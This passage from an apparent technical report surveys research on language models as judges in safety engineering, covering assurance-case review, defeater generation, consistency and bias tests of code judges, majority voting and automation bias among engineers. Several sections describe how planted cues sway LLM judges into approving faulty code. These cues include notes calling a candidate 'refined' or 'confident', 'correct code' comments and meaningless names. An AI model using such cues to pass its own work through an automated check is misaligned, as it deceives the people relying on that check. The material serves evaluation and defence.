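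This suggests that stronger models find more, but the test is lenient because the models had the principles in their instructions and a program counted a principle as found when certain words appeared in the output. The models were not merely repeating the prompt, since a control run without the instructions produced the most hazards specific to AI tools. However, keyword matches don't show that an engineer could use what the models wrote.

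### How to read a safety argument

Once a team has found and dealt with the hazards, it may have to convince a regulator that the product is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Many teams draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six main elements of GSN. Goals (rectangles) state claims, strategies (parallelograms) give the reasoning that divides a claim into smaller ones, and solutions (circles) present evidence. The other three record context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal means the team has not yet developed the argument for it.

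Suppose the team has corrected the alarm so that it polls every 0.9 seconds. The top goal is that the monitor raises an alarm within 2 seconds of losing the signal. The strategy is to add up the delays, which gives two smaller goals: the monitor detects the loss within 1.8 seconds, and the alarm sounds within 0.1 seconds of detection. A timing calculation supports the first, and a test record supports the second. A reviewer works down from the top goal to the evidence, checking at each step whether the lower elements are enough to justify the one above.

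Real assurance cases can be far larger. One for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents. Reviewers of such a case may mostly check its presentation. Conventional tools help most with checking structure, such as whether every claim leads to evidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that they offer little support for judging content.

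### Models as reviewers of assurance cases

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether language models could take on more of this review. It used four published cases, including one for a pump that gives patients pain relief and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed each case against the four criteria in the GSN standard. These cover whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is sound, whether it is expressed clearly and completely, and whether it withstands criticism.

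The researchers guided the models with what they call predicate-based rules, which set out the steps of the review and a fixed form for the answer. The model writes an "Issue" with the label of the faulty element, a "Description" of the fault and a "Suggest" entry with a remedy. No logic program evaluates these entries, so the rules make a review more specific but do not ensure that it is correct.

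The researchers gave each model three prompts: a basic prompt, one with the rules, and one with the rules and an example review. With five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews. The researchers had no list of the faults in each case, so they could not calculate false acceptance or false rejection. Instead, one of them rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), following guidelines agreed with a colleague. The table shows the results for the prompt with the rules and an example, averaged over the four criteria.

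| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.53 |

DeepSeek-R1 came first on all three measures. Yu and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning, and note that its suggestions were more concrete than the other models' even with the basic prompt. Only one person rated the reviews, so the narrow lead over GPT-4.1 could partly reflect that person's taste. A clearer result is that every model scored much better for being informative than for being useful, so a detailed review often gave the developers little they could act on.

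The pump's case uses the label G3 for two goals, one about giving too much medicine and one about giving too little. The goal about too much medicine has no supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 found this gap and suggested adding test results or other evidence. Gemini reported that neither goal had support, although the case supports the one about too little medicine.

All four models missed some undeveloped goals and some duplicate labels, though they consistently found at least half of the duplicates. A short script could find both kinds of fault every time in a case stored as structured data. A team would do better to run such a script first and use the model for objections that require understanding the text.

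The models also sometimes called a claim unclear because it cited an external document that was missing from the prompt. This made their reviews less useful on clarity and completeness, and a developer who had the document would have to dismiss each such objection.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people must still review and correct the output. Their reasons include missed gaps, references to elements that don't exist, and the risk that reviewers rely too much on the model. The models also rated the cases, and their ratings agreed about as well as chance would predict, with a chance-corrected agreement between −0.16 and 0.15. If a team required a minimum rating, whether a case passed would therefore depend heavily on which model the team chose. All four models are now more than a year old, so newer models may have lower error rates, but showing this would require a new test on cases with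 known faults.

### Reasons to doubt a claim

Reviewers can record an objection in the assurance case itself as a defeater, which is a stated reason to doubt a claim or its evidence. In *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024), the claim that a drone has enough battery charge for its mission has the defeater "Unless the battery monitor is not calibrated/inaccurate". The team must then show that the monitor is accurate, change the design or weaken the claim.

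A less obvious defeater for the corrected alarm is that the sensor may keep answering polls after it has slipped off the patient. The claim is about losing the patient's signal, but the calculation uses missed polls, so the argument depends on an unstated assumption that losing the signal always causes missed polls. If the sensor still replies, the monitor never registers a miss and the alarm never sounds. The sum of 1.8 and 0.1 seconds is still correct, and pulling the cable would not reveal the fault because that would stop the replies. The team could require each reply to contain a fresh, valid reading, then test the alarm by lifting the sensor off the patient.

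Gohar and Lutz tested GPT-3.5 on 123 defeaters written by people. Of these, 103 came from the assurance case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beams, and 20 concerned a drone's battery. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no other information about the system. It fully matched more than half of the defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. This is a strong result for such an old model, although a partial match may leave out the detail that matters.

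The model struggled with defeaters that challenge an unstated assumption, which is the result most relevant to the alarm. One collider claim relies on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts, unlike the model, doubted that this was the right signal to monitor, because another signal of similar frequency might make a fault look like normal operation.

The model also produced five new and feasible defeaters for the drone. One was about dodging repeated interference, with an attack by birds as the example, and the researchers confirmed that this happens quite often. Other objections were redundant or far-fetched, such as those about budget constraints. The matching figures measure how many known defeaters the model found, but not how much of its output an analyst would have to discard.

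### Who decides whether an objection is good?

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) studied the quality of 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had generated for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control in earlier work by Viger and colleagues. Two reviewers had scored whether each defeater identified a flaw, located it in the argument and explained why it mattered. A score of 0 meant absent or unsuitable, 1 meant generic, and 2 meant specific and reasonable.

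"Unless the sensor keeps answering polls after it has slipped off the patient" could score a 2 for the flaw. "Unless the timing is unreliable" would probably score a 1, because it applies to almost any device.

For the cruise control, one reviewer gave the top score to 55 of the 75 explanations and the other to 50. But the published totals imply that both gave it to only 36 or 37 of the same explanations, about as many as if each had assigned their top scores at random. For the collider, both gave the top score to about half of the 97 explanations. A claim that "70% of the defeaters were well explained" could therefore be true for either reviewer, but a team couldn't use it to decide which ones to read.

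Rohlinger and colleagues trained a small classifier on defeaters that the reviewers had mostly agreed on, then tested it on those they had disagreed on. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 and argue that the classifier reduces subjectivity, but it scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately. The higher figure seems to come from counting a verdict as correct if it matches either reviewer, which is easy when they disagree.

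On the 42 disputed cruise-control defeaters, the classifier rated 40 of the explanations specific and reasonable. The published counts imply that a program giving every explanation the top score would also have matched at least one reviewer in 40 cases. Used as a filter, this classifier would discard very little and approve weak objections. Using it to sort defeaters by topic or find near-duplicates would be safer.

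### Adding a solver

A conventional program can check some of the reasoning exactly. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) describes a tool in which a language model proposes smaller goals and translates goals into formal constraints. A person corrects them, and a constraint solver checks whether the smaller goals together imply the larger one. If they don't, the solver can produce a counterexample.

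For the alarm, the solver would confirm that delays of at most 1.8 and 0.1 seconds add up to less than 2 seconds. If an engineer changed the polling interval to 1 second, the solver would report that the total could reach 2.1 seconds. This is the same division of labour as in the formula check for tool qualification, and it catches arithmetic errors that a reviewer might miss.

But the solver can only reason about goals that are in the case. It would accept the alarm argument without detecting the unstated assumption that a lost signal causes missed polls. Chen and colleagues found that cases generated by 2023 models were 50% to 80% similar to cases written by people. That figure doesn't show whether the generated cases left out a minor detail or the condition on which everything else depended.

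### More objections, or a more convincing gap?

Supporters value language models because they can keep raising objections without getting tired or attached to a design. Gohar and Lutz point out that writing defeaters by hand is slow and that people trying to prove a claim tend to look for evidence in its favour. The attack by birds supports their view. If a model offers ten objections and only one is new and valid, an analyst may lose half an hour on the other nine, but preventing a crash is worth that time.

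Critics answer that listing possible failures is different from testing the argument. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, Graydon observes that this research often treats hazards or failure conditions as defeaters, although these differ from flaws in logic, and that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. For example, a thorough hazard analysis of the drone should already have included the birds. The alarm's defeater, by contrast, concerns a gap between the evidence and the claim, which is the kind GPT-3.5 was weakest at finding.

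Fluent text may make a weak argument look finished. Odu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in templates for assurance cases but sometimes misunderstood the relationships the templates required. A case can therefore have the expected layout before anyone has established that its argument holds. Similarly, the models' reviews scored far higher for informativeness than for usefulness. Neither result proves that a reader would be misled, but engineers in the study by Lubos and colleagues found most of a model's explanations plausible even where they had rejected its verdicts.

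The experiments by Gohar and Lutz and by Yu and colleagues scored the models' output but did not measure how analysts used it. A direct test would give two groups of analysts assurance cases with known gaps, show only one group the model's objections, and count the gaps each group found. Without such a test, it is sensible for analysts to write down their own objections before they see the model's. This saves them less time, but twenty well-phrased objections to the timing calculation are then less likely to distract them from asking whether a sensor that responds is still attached to the patient.

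## Experiments that repeat or reword the question

Reference labels take experts a long time to produce and are sometimes wrong, but a team can find some of a judging component's errors without them. The team gives the component the same artefact twice, or changes something that should not matter, such as a name in the code, and counts how often the verdict changes. If the component calls the 1.5-second alarm design compliant on Monday and non-compliant on Tuesday, the team knows that one of the verdicts is wrong without having to draw the timeline.

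The count also gives a minimum error rate. When two verdicts on one artefact contradict each other, one of them is wrong, so a component that changes its verdict on 20% of artefacts is wrong in at least 10% of its verdicts. The count gives no maximum, because a program that always answers "compliant" never changes its verdict but misses every defect.

### Why identical inputs get different verdicts

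A language model usually picks each piece of its reply at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely piece.

Suppose a model gives "compliant" a probability of 55% and "non-compliant" 45%. If the software samples from these probabilities, two runs will give different answers about half the time. At temperature zero, every run returns "compliant". The model's underlying probabilities are the same, but the team can no longer see from repeated runs that the decision was close.

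Some variation remains even at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A vendor's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. If two pieces of text are almost equally likely to come next, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. A team that runs an open-weight model itself can avoid the problem by fixing the batch size or using software that always adds in the same order, though this usually makes the model slower.

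Silent updates by a vendor are another cause. The customer cannot prevent them, but running the judge on the same set of artefacts every day should reveal any large change.

The experiments described here give few figures for temperature zero. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used temperature zero for six judges in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They still ran the hosted models three times and averaged the results to allow for "minor stochastic variations", but do not report how many verdicts changed.

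### Repeating 5,352 comparisons

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard measured the effects of both repeating and rewording the question. They used 5,352 pairs from the benchmark in *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In 2,103 pairs, the candidates are programs that try to solve the same problem; in 2,409, they are repairs of a faulty program; and in 840, they are unit tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. Only one candidate in each pair is correct. The judge wrote its own answer first and then had to choose candidate A or B, so guessing would score 50%.

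The judges were a GPT model whose version the paper does not state and two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The temperature was 0.6. The consistency rate is the fraction of pairs on which a judge made the same choice in two runs.

Qwen3-4B was consistent on 83.6% of the program pairs, 91.4% of the repairs and 70.6% of the unit tests. The rates for Qwen2.5-Coder were 58.6%, 65.8% and 50.4%. Random choices between two options would match half the time, so Qwen2.5-Coder was no more consistent on unit tests than random choice.

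Consistency also depended on difficulty, which the benchmark measures by how many strong models judge a pair correctly. For unit tests, Qwen3-4B's consistency fell from 86% on easy pairs to 59% on hard ones. A team that checks consistency only on easy examples will therefore overestimate it.

### Twelve cues that should not matter

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a 2023 paper on chat answers, described three of the biases that later researchers looked for in judges of code. Judges may favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because they wrote it themselves. In the paper's tests, most judges favoured whichever answer came first. In March 2025, He and colleagues still found no thorough study of such biases in software engineering.

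*Bias in the Loop* tests twelve cues: the order of the candidates and eleven short notes in the prompt that describe them. One note calls candidate A "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and candidate B the original draft. Others say that A follows an expert handbook, comes from a well-known model or has a confident tone. The researchers used the same descriptions whether A was right or wrong, and they did not change the code. They mention a "robustness rate" without defining it, but in practice they compare accuracy with and without each note.

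The table shows accuracy on program pairs for some of the notes, first with the correct program in position A, then in position B. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

| Note about candidate A | Qwen3-4B: A correct | B correct | Average | Qwen2.5-Coder: A correct | B correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
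| Confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 78.1% | 23.9% | 51.0% |
| Preferred by 90% of developers | 61.3% | 76.0% | 68.6% | 58.3% | 47.2% | 52.7% |
| Rich formatting and trivia | 64.0% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Extended, detailed response | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

Even without a note, Qwen3-4B did better when the correct program came second, and Qwen2.5-Coder when it came first.

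The notes show how a cue can inflate reported accuracy. Calling the first program a refined revision makes Qwen3-4B choose it more often without helping the model tell a correct program from a faulty one. The note raises accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7% when the correct program comes first and lowers it from 75.4% to 65.5% when the correct program comes second, so the average hardly changes. If researchers always put the correct program first, the note would seem to improve the judge. A team's test set can inflate accuracy by accident in the same way if its correct programs tend to have tidier comments or later version numbers, and the judge would lose that advantage on new work.

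A cue can also make a judge look reliable when its accuracy is no better than chance. On unit tests, the note about a confident tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder's consistency rate from 50% to 81% because the model became more likely to choose A each time. Its accuracy, averaged over the two positions, stayed at 50%.

Contrary to what one might expect, both models chose candidate A less often when given a note that 90% of developers preferred its style, or a note that it gave an extended response. The second result does not contradict the idea that judges favour long answers, because the note described A as long without lengthening it.

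Qwen2.5-Coder chose the "refined" program in about 85% of pairs, whether it was correct or not. A note that a program has been edited for correctness gives a human reviewer some reason to prefer it, especially if the choice is close, but the model preferred the "refined" program far more often than it would have if it had used the note only to settle close choices. It chose the program with the "confident" tone in about 92% of pairs, although tone is no evidence of correctness.

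Zhao and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind two of Qwen2.5-Coder's decisions. On a hard pair with the correct program first, the model gave that program a probability of 0.012. Adding the note about a confident tone raised the probability to 0.707 and changed the verdict. On an easy pair with the correct program second, the same note lowered the correct program's probability from 0.977 to 0.594, but the verdict stayed the same. A cue can therefore weaken a judgement without changing the verdict, and a team that counts only verdicts would miss the effect. Two pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

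### A problem with the GPT results

The GPT judge's accuracy on unit tests fell from 77.46% to 60.96% with the note about formatting and trivia, according to the results table. The paper's introduction gives the lower figure as 62.51%, which the table lists as the result for the note about a well-known model. The paper reports GPT's accuracy only for pairs with the correct candidate first, so it cannot show whether the same note would have raised GPT's accuracy in the other order, as it did for both Qwen models.

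A more serious problem is that in all 33 of the table's overall results for GPT with a note (11 notes on three tasks), the change from GPT's baseline equals the change for Qwen3-4B to a hundredth of a percentage point. The note about formatting and trivia, for example, lowered both models' unit-test results by exactly 16.50 points. In the results by difficulty, the table has 97.50% for GPT wherever adding Qwen3-4B's change to GPT's baseline would give more than 97.5% (in some places, more than 100%).

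Two different models would not produce this pattern independently. A mistake in preparing the table is one possible explanation. Until the researchers account for the match, the GPT figures should not count as evidence that a larger model has the same weakness. Similar caution applies to GPT's overall consistency rates, because they are all within 2.5 points of Qwen3-4B's.

### When there is no verdict to read

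Qwen3-4B returned a readable choice for only 44% of the inputs, compared with 99% for Qwen2.5-Coder. In many of the other cases, it kept writing until it reached its output limit, or it started solving the programming problem instead of judging the candidates. *Bias in the Loop* excludes these replies from its accuracy figures.

This makes Qwen3-4B look much more useful than it was. On repairs, it answered only 42% of the cases and chose correctly in about 77% of those, so it gave a correct, readable verdict on about a third of all the cases. Judging from the published totals, it probably also answered easy pairs more often than hard ones.

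The more accurate model was therefore less dependable as a software component. If a gate treats an unreadable reply as a pass, more than half of all changes could go through without a verdict.

### Comments, names and unused code

The notes in *Bias in the Loop* are outside the code, so a team can remove them by writing a neutral prompt. Moon and colleagues instead put cues in the code itself. They took 200 beginner-level competition problems for each of five programming languages, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution. They removed the existing comments, made changes that did not affect what the programs did, and asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 whether each program was correct.

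The table shows the results for Python, with false acceptance before the slash and false rejection after it.

| Judge | Original code | Comment: "correct code" | Comments describing the wrong task | Random 24-letter names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% / 15.3% | 49.0% / 7.8% | 17.5% / 39.5% | 44.6% / 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% / 20.3% | 48.2% / 11.9% | 23.5% / 31.2% | 48.2% / 15.7% |
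| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% / 35.8% | 34.7% / 17.2% | 14.5% / 51.3% | 31.0% / 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% / 51.0% | 41.9% / 16.7% | 7.0% / 75.5% | 18.1% / 50.0% |

A two-word comment made every judge more lenient. Llama's false acceptance rate more than doubled, yet its balanced accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs and now rejected far fewer. A team that looked only at balanced accuracy would conclude that the comment had helped.

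Comments that described the wrong task had the opposite effect. The judges had to decide only whether the program solved the problem, and it still did, though a reviewer might reasonably object to such comments because they would mislead the next programmer.

Meaningless variable names generally made the models more lenient, even though they make code harder for people to read. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini's false acceptance rate on Python from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues point out that the test with unused functions cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

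One attempted remedy was to have Gemini write test cases before judging. The "correct code" comment then raised false acceptance by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. However, the new prompt also made Gemini reject 36% of the unaltered correct programs, up from 20%. The tests on requirement conformance likewise showed that asking for explanations and fixes can change how strict a judge is.

Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better when they saw the full response, including its comments and reasoning, than when they saw only the code. Removing all comments before judging would get rid of misleading ones, whether they were mistakes or deliberate manipulation, but it could also make the judges less accurate. A team could instead judge the program both with and without comments, and have a person look at it if the verdicts differ.

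### A model's own family and other languages

A pipeline may use one model to write code and another from the same vendor to judge it. If models prefer the work of their own family, the judge will tend to approve that code too easily. *Bias in the Loop* tested the simplest version of this by adding a note that told the judge its own model family had written candidate A. The note changed accuracy by at most 5.5 points in any task and position, compared with up to 37 points for the note about a confident tone, and the judge showed no consistent preference for A.

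This is weak evidence that no such preference exists, because only the label on the code changed. A real preference could come from style, such as familiar names or error handling. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Spiliopoulou and others which found that judges gave higher scores to outputs from their own model family. Researchers could measure this on code by having judges from several families assess the same faulty programs and checking whether each judge passes more of those its own family wrote.

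Language also matters, because many companies write their comments and requirements in languages other than English. Katzy and colleagues had people label errors in 12,500 model-written code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Model judges agreed with the annotators more closely than any other automatic method did, but they were unstable across languages, tended to be too critical and missed important errors of language and meaning. A stricter repetition test would translate one set of requirements into each language and count the verdicts that changed, since a requirement such as "The monitor shall raise an alarm within 2 seconds" sets the same limit in Polish as in English.

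### Requirements and legal text

Two studies described earlier ran similar tests on text. The conversational rewording by Reinpold and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's precision by 13 points, a larger change than some of the notes caused on code. In each of Ding and Lindén's repeat runs, the Volvo Penta system missed seven to nine applicable sections.

The Volvo Penta totals look steady, but they don't show whether the system misses the same eight sections in every run. If it does, repetition will never reveal them. If it misses a different eight each time, a section dismissed in one run will probably appear in the next, and combining the runs would recover most of the missed sections. A repetition test should therefore compare the verdicts on each section as well as the totals.

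A team could prepare several versions of the alarm design with the same timing. One might use the phrase "two consecutive missed polls" and another "the second poll in a row without a reply". A third could give the interval as 1,500 milliseconds, and a fourth could put the interval after the two-miss rule. The judge should rate all four "non-compliant". An engineer must check that the rewording keeps the meaning, since "after two polls" could mean two polls in total.

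### What swapping, fixed formats and checklists achieve

Swapping the order of two candidates takes little effort and catches many unreliable choices. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges predict which of two suggestions a developer had preferred, with at least 500 pairs each for code completion, chat and code edits. They showed each pair in both orders. On completions, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the developer in 55.6% of all pairs and in 68.1% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same. These figures appear to count a changed choice as an error. If so, Claude kept its choice in about 82% of pairs, and a person would have to decide the other 18%.

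For some models, much less would be left. Llama 3.1 70B's figures for chat were 27.8% and 66.8%, which implies that it kept its choice in only about 42% of pairs. The 39-point gap is well above the 8 to 24 points the paper's text gives for general-purpose models.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a preference that stays the same in both orders. In chat, the judges tended to prefer longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. On code edits, even the best judge matched developers in only 56% of the pairs where its choice was stable. This was partly because the task is hard. When human annotators judged 30 of the edits, their majority matched the original developer's choice only two thirds of the time. GPT-5, from August 2025, was among the judges, so problems with order were not limited to small or very old models. The 2026 models still need to be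 tested in the same way.

Judging one candidate at a time avoids the problem, and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses this method for that reason. But Jiang and colleagues found that judges identified correct code better by comparing two candidates than by scoring each separately. Most gates have only one candidate to judge anyway, but their prompts can still contain lists, such as 20 requirements or several files, which a team can shuffle.

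Software can force a model's reply to end in "compliant" or "non-compliant". This fixed format would prevent most of the unreadable replies from a model like Qwen3-4B, but it would not make the model better at judging. If the model's reasoning has strayed from the question, a forced verdict may only be a guess. The format should therefore also allow "no verdict", and a gate should stop when it receives that answer.

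Checklists replace one broad question with several narrow ones. For the alarm, the questions could ask for each value the timing formula needs. Measured results are mixed. Jin and Chen's checklist prompt reduced GPT-4o's false rejections on one collection of tasks and increased them on another. Katzy and colleagues divided their error types into smaller groups for the judges, but the judges still missed important errors. A checklist cannot catch a fault that none of its questions covers.

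### What voting can and cannot correct

A team can also run the same component several times and take the majority verdict. *Bias in the Loop* recommends combining repeated runs, but it judges each pair only twice, which is too few times to measure the effect of a majority vote. The paper's consistency rates can still show how much voting could help.

Suppose a component judges 100 defective designs. It rejects 60 of them in 95% of runs, another 20 in 60% of runs, and the last 20 in only 10%. A single run catches 71 on average. A majority vote over five independent runs catches about 74, and the figure approaches 80 as the number of runs grows. Voting makes the component more reliable on the designs it usually judges correctly, but it also removes the occasional lucky rejection in the last group, so the false acceptance rate can't fall below 20% however many votes are taken.

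The disagreement between two runs sets an upper limit on the benefit. If the less common verdict on an artefact appears with probability m, voting can improve accuracy on that artefact by at most m. Two independent runs disagree with probability

2m(1 − m)

which is never less than m, because m is at most one half. The average gain from voting therefore cannot exceed the share of artefacts on which two runs disagree. On repairs, Qwen3-4B disagreed with itself in 8.6% of pairs and chose wrongly in about 23% of those it answered. Even unlimited voting would leave an error rate of at least about 14%.

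A majority vote may be the wrong rule for a safety gate. If the component accepts a defective design in 30% of runs, requiring three acceptances out of three reduces the chance of passing it to 2.7%. But if it accepts a sound design in 90% of runs, the same rule will reject that design 27% of the time. *Bias in the Loop* suggests treating disagreement as a reason to run tests or ask a person, which makes more use of the disagreement than a majority vote does.

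Voting cannot remove errors that occur in every run. Such errors can arise when a comment in the code makes the judge more lenient, when the prompt always puts the same candidate first, or when the model consistently misreads a term in the requirement. At temperature zero, extra votes add almost nothing because the runs are nearly identical. Varying the order, wording and comments between runs can expose some of these errors, but not those caused by a page that the script left out of the prompt.

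## Studies of engineers who work with a model's verdicts

Teams that use a model as a judge usually leave the final decision to a person. The protection this gives depends on what people do after seeing the model's verdict. Researchers have studied this through experiments, interviews and code review records.

### Trusting a tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated result and discounting evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check code for vulnerabilities, distinguishes two errors it causes. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when an engineer reads that the 1.5-second alarm design is "compliant" and signs it off. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, if the component lists three faults elsewhere in the document, the engineer may check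 those three and never reach the polling rule.

Some engineers do the opposite and ignore the tool, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Nurses and control-room operators call this alarm fatigue. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a developer says that after a large number of false positives, "you miss the real issues because you start ignoring the feedback".

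False alarms also take a lot of time. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) gave developers 15 minutes to judge each set of five warnings from a code analyser. They made only 124 of 240 possible decisions, an average of about six minutes per decision. At that pace, an engineer would need about 28 hours to check the 292 rejections in the earlier example of 1,000 artefacts, 24 of them spent on sound artefacts. She might well stop reading the rejections, although 45 of them are correct.

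The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion presented as coming from an AI system if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

Engineers who are responsible for a product may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, paid online workers did tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts do tasks from their own field. Experiments with professional engineers are therefore more informative here than the much larger experiment on data labelling.

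### Professional reviewers with a review in front of them

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The developers averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers had planted 48 faults, ranging from duplicated code to wrong logic, across 12 programs.

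The developers reviewed some programs without help, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a review that covered every planted fault. The researchers wrote this complete review themselves but told the developers that it was automatic. The researchers analysed 24 final reviews for each condition.

| Average per review, unless stated | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
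|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review did not help the developers find more of the planted faults. It covered 42% of them on average, and the developers added few of the rest to it. For example, GPT-4 missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. The extra issues it raised were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers gave them an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults.

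Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied reviews steered the developers' attention. Without help, the developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 when they started from GPT-4's review. Skipping lines was an error of omission if the developers would otherwise have found faults in them.

The study shows more clearly that GPT-4's review failed to help than that it made people search less. GPT-4 may have found the same easy faults that the developers would have found anyway, in which case a developer who searched as hard as usual would still end up with 50% of the faults. Developers who received the complete review added 5.6 issues of their own. Those without help reported 7.7, but roughly two of these were planted faults, so both groups found about the same number of other issues.

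Neither kind of supplied review saved time. The differences in the table are not statistically significant, and a study of this size could miss a moderate effect. But the result for the complete review still matters because it does not depend on GPT-4, which is now an old model. Even when the review listed every planted fault, the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

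Participants' confidence poorly reflected how much they had missed. They found twice as many planted faults with the complete review as without help, but felt only slightly more confident.

Directing reviewers' attention can also be useful. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and others in which 85 people reviewed code with or without earlier comments. The comments helped them find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, with 106 people, Fregnan and others found that reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. A tool that puts the riskiest files first could therefore help, if it ranks them correctly.

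### Students inspecting requirements

The best evidence on requirements comes from novices. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, asked 34 computer engineering students to look for nine types of "smell" in the requirements documents for two video games. A smell is a sign of possible trouble, such as a vague pronoun or two requirements with conflicting numbers. In May 2025, each student inspected one document with ChatGPT (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1) and the other without it, a week apart.

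The students detected smells more accurately without ChatGPT, with F1 scores about 8% higher, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. ChatGPT did not save them time or affect how well they judged whether a smell they had found was harmful.

Using ChatGPT may also have slowed the students' learning. Those who started without it improved by about 12% in the second session, while those who started with it improved by only about 7%. This effect can be separated from the immediate harm only if the two groups were equally skilled at the start. Broccia and colleagues matched the groups on the students' self-rated experience but did not measure their skill.

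They suggest that the students relied on ChatGPT for part of the inspection instead of reading closely. This is plausible, and engineers in the study by Lubos and colleagues also moved towards a model's verdicts after seeing them. But the published analysis doesn't compare ChatGPT's answers with the students', so it cannot show whether the students accepted wrong answers or overlooked smells that ChatGPT had missed. Experienced inspectors might also use the tool differently.

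Neither experiment involved safety engineers or deliberately wrong verdicts. Researchers could measure errors of commission directly by giving engineers both right and wrong verdicts, including "compliant" for the 1.5-second alarm design, and counting how often the engineers overrule each kind.

### What engineers delegate and what they keep

Interviews show which tasks engineers are willing to hand over to a model. For *LLM-Assisted Requirements Decomposition in Automotive Software Engineering*, Hoàng and Rååd (2026) interviewed 12 engineers at Volvo Cars in March 2026 about decomposition, which means dividing a high-level requirement into more detailed ones for parts of the vehicle. For example, an engineer might divide the alarm's 2-second limit into at most 1.8 seconds for detecting the loss and 0.1 for sounding the alarm, with 0.1 in reserve. Eight of the engineers interviewed already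 used generative AI daily.

Eleven said it reduced their mental effort, for instance in phrasing requirements or exploring an unfamiliar subject. Nine described it as an assistant or brainstorming partner, and one called it an "extra pair of eyes" that they could use without disturbing a colleague. Seven thought it improved the wording of requirements.

The engineers were less willing to trust a model with the content of a requirement. Eight said that models lacked knowledge of the product or the team, six worried about missing technical or safety details, and five worried about requirements at the wrong level of detail. For example, a model that splits the alarm's time limit may write two clear requirements that don't account for the half second the chosen processor needs to respond. The engineers therefore wanted people to check the output before using it.

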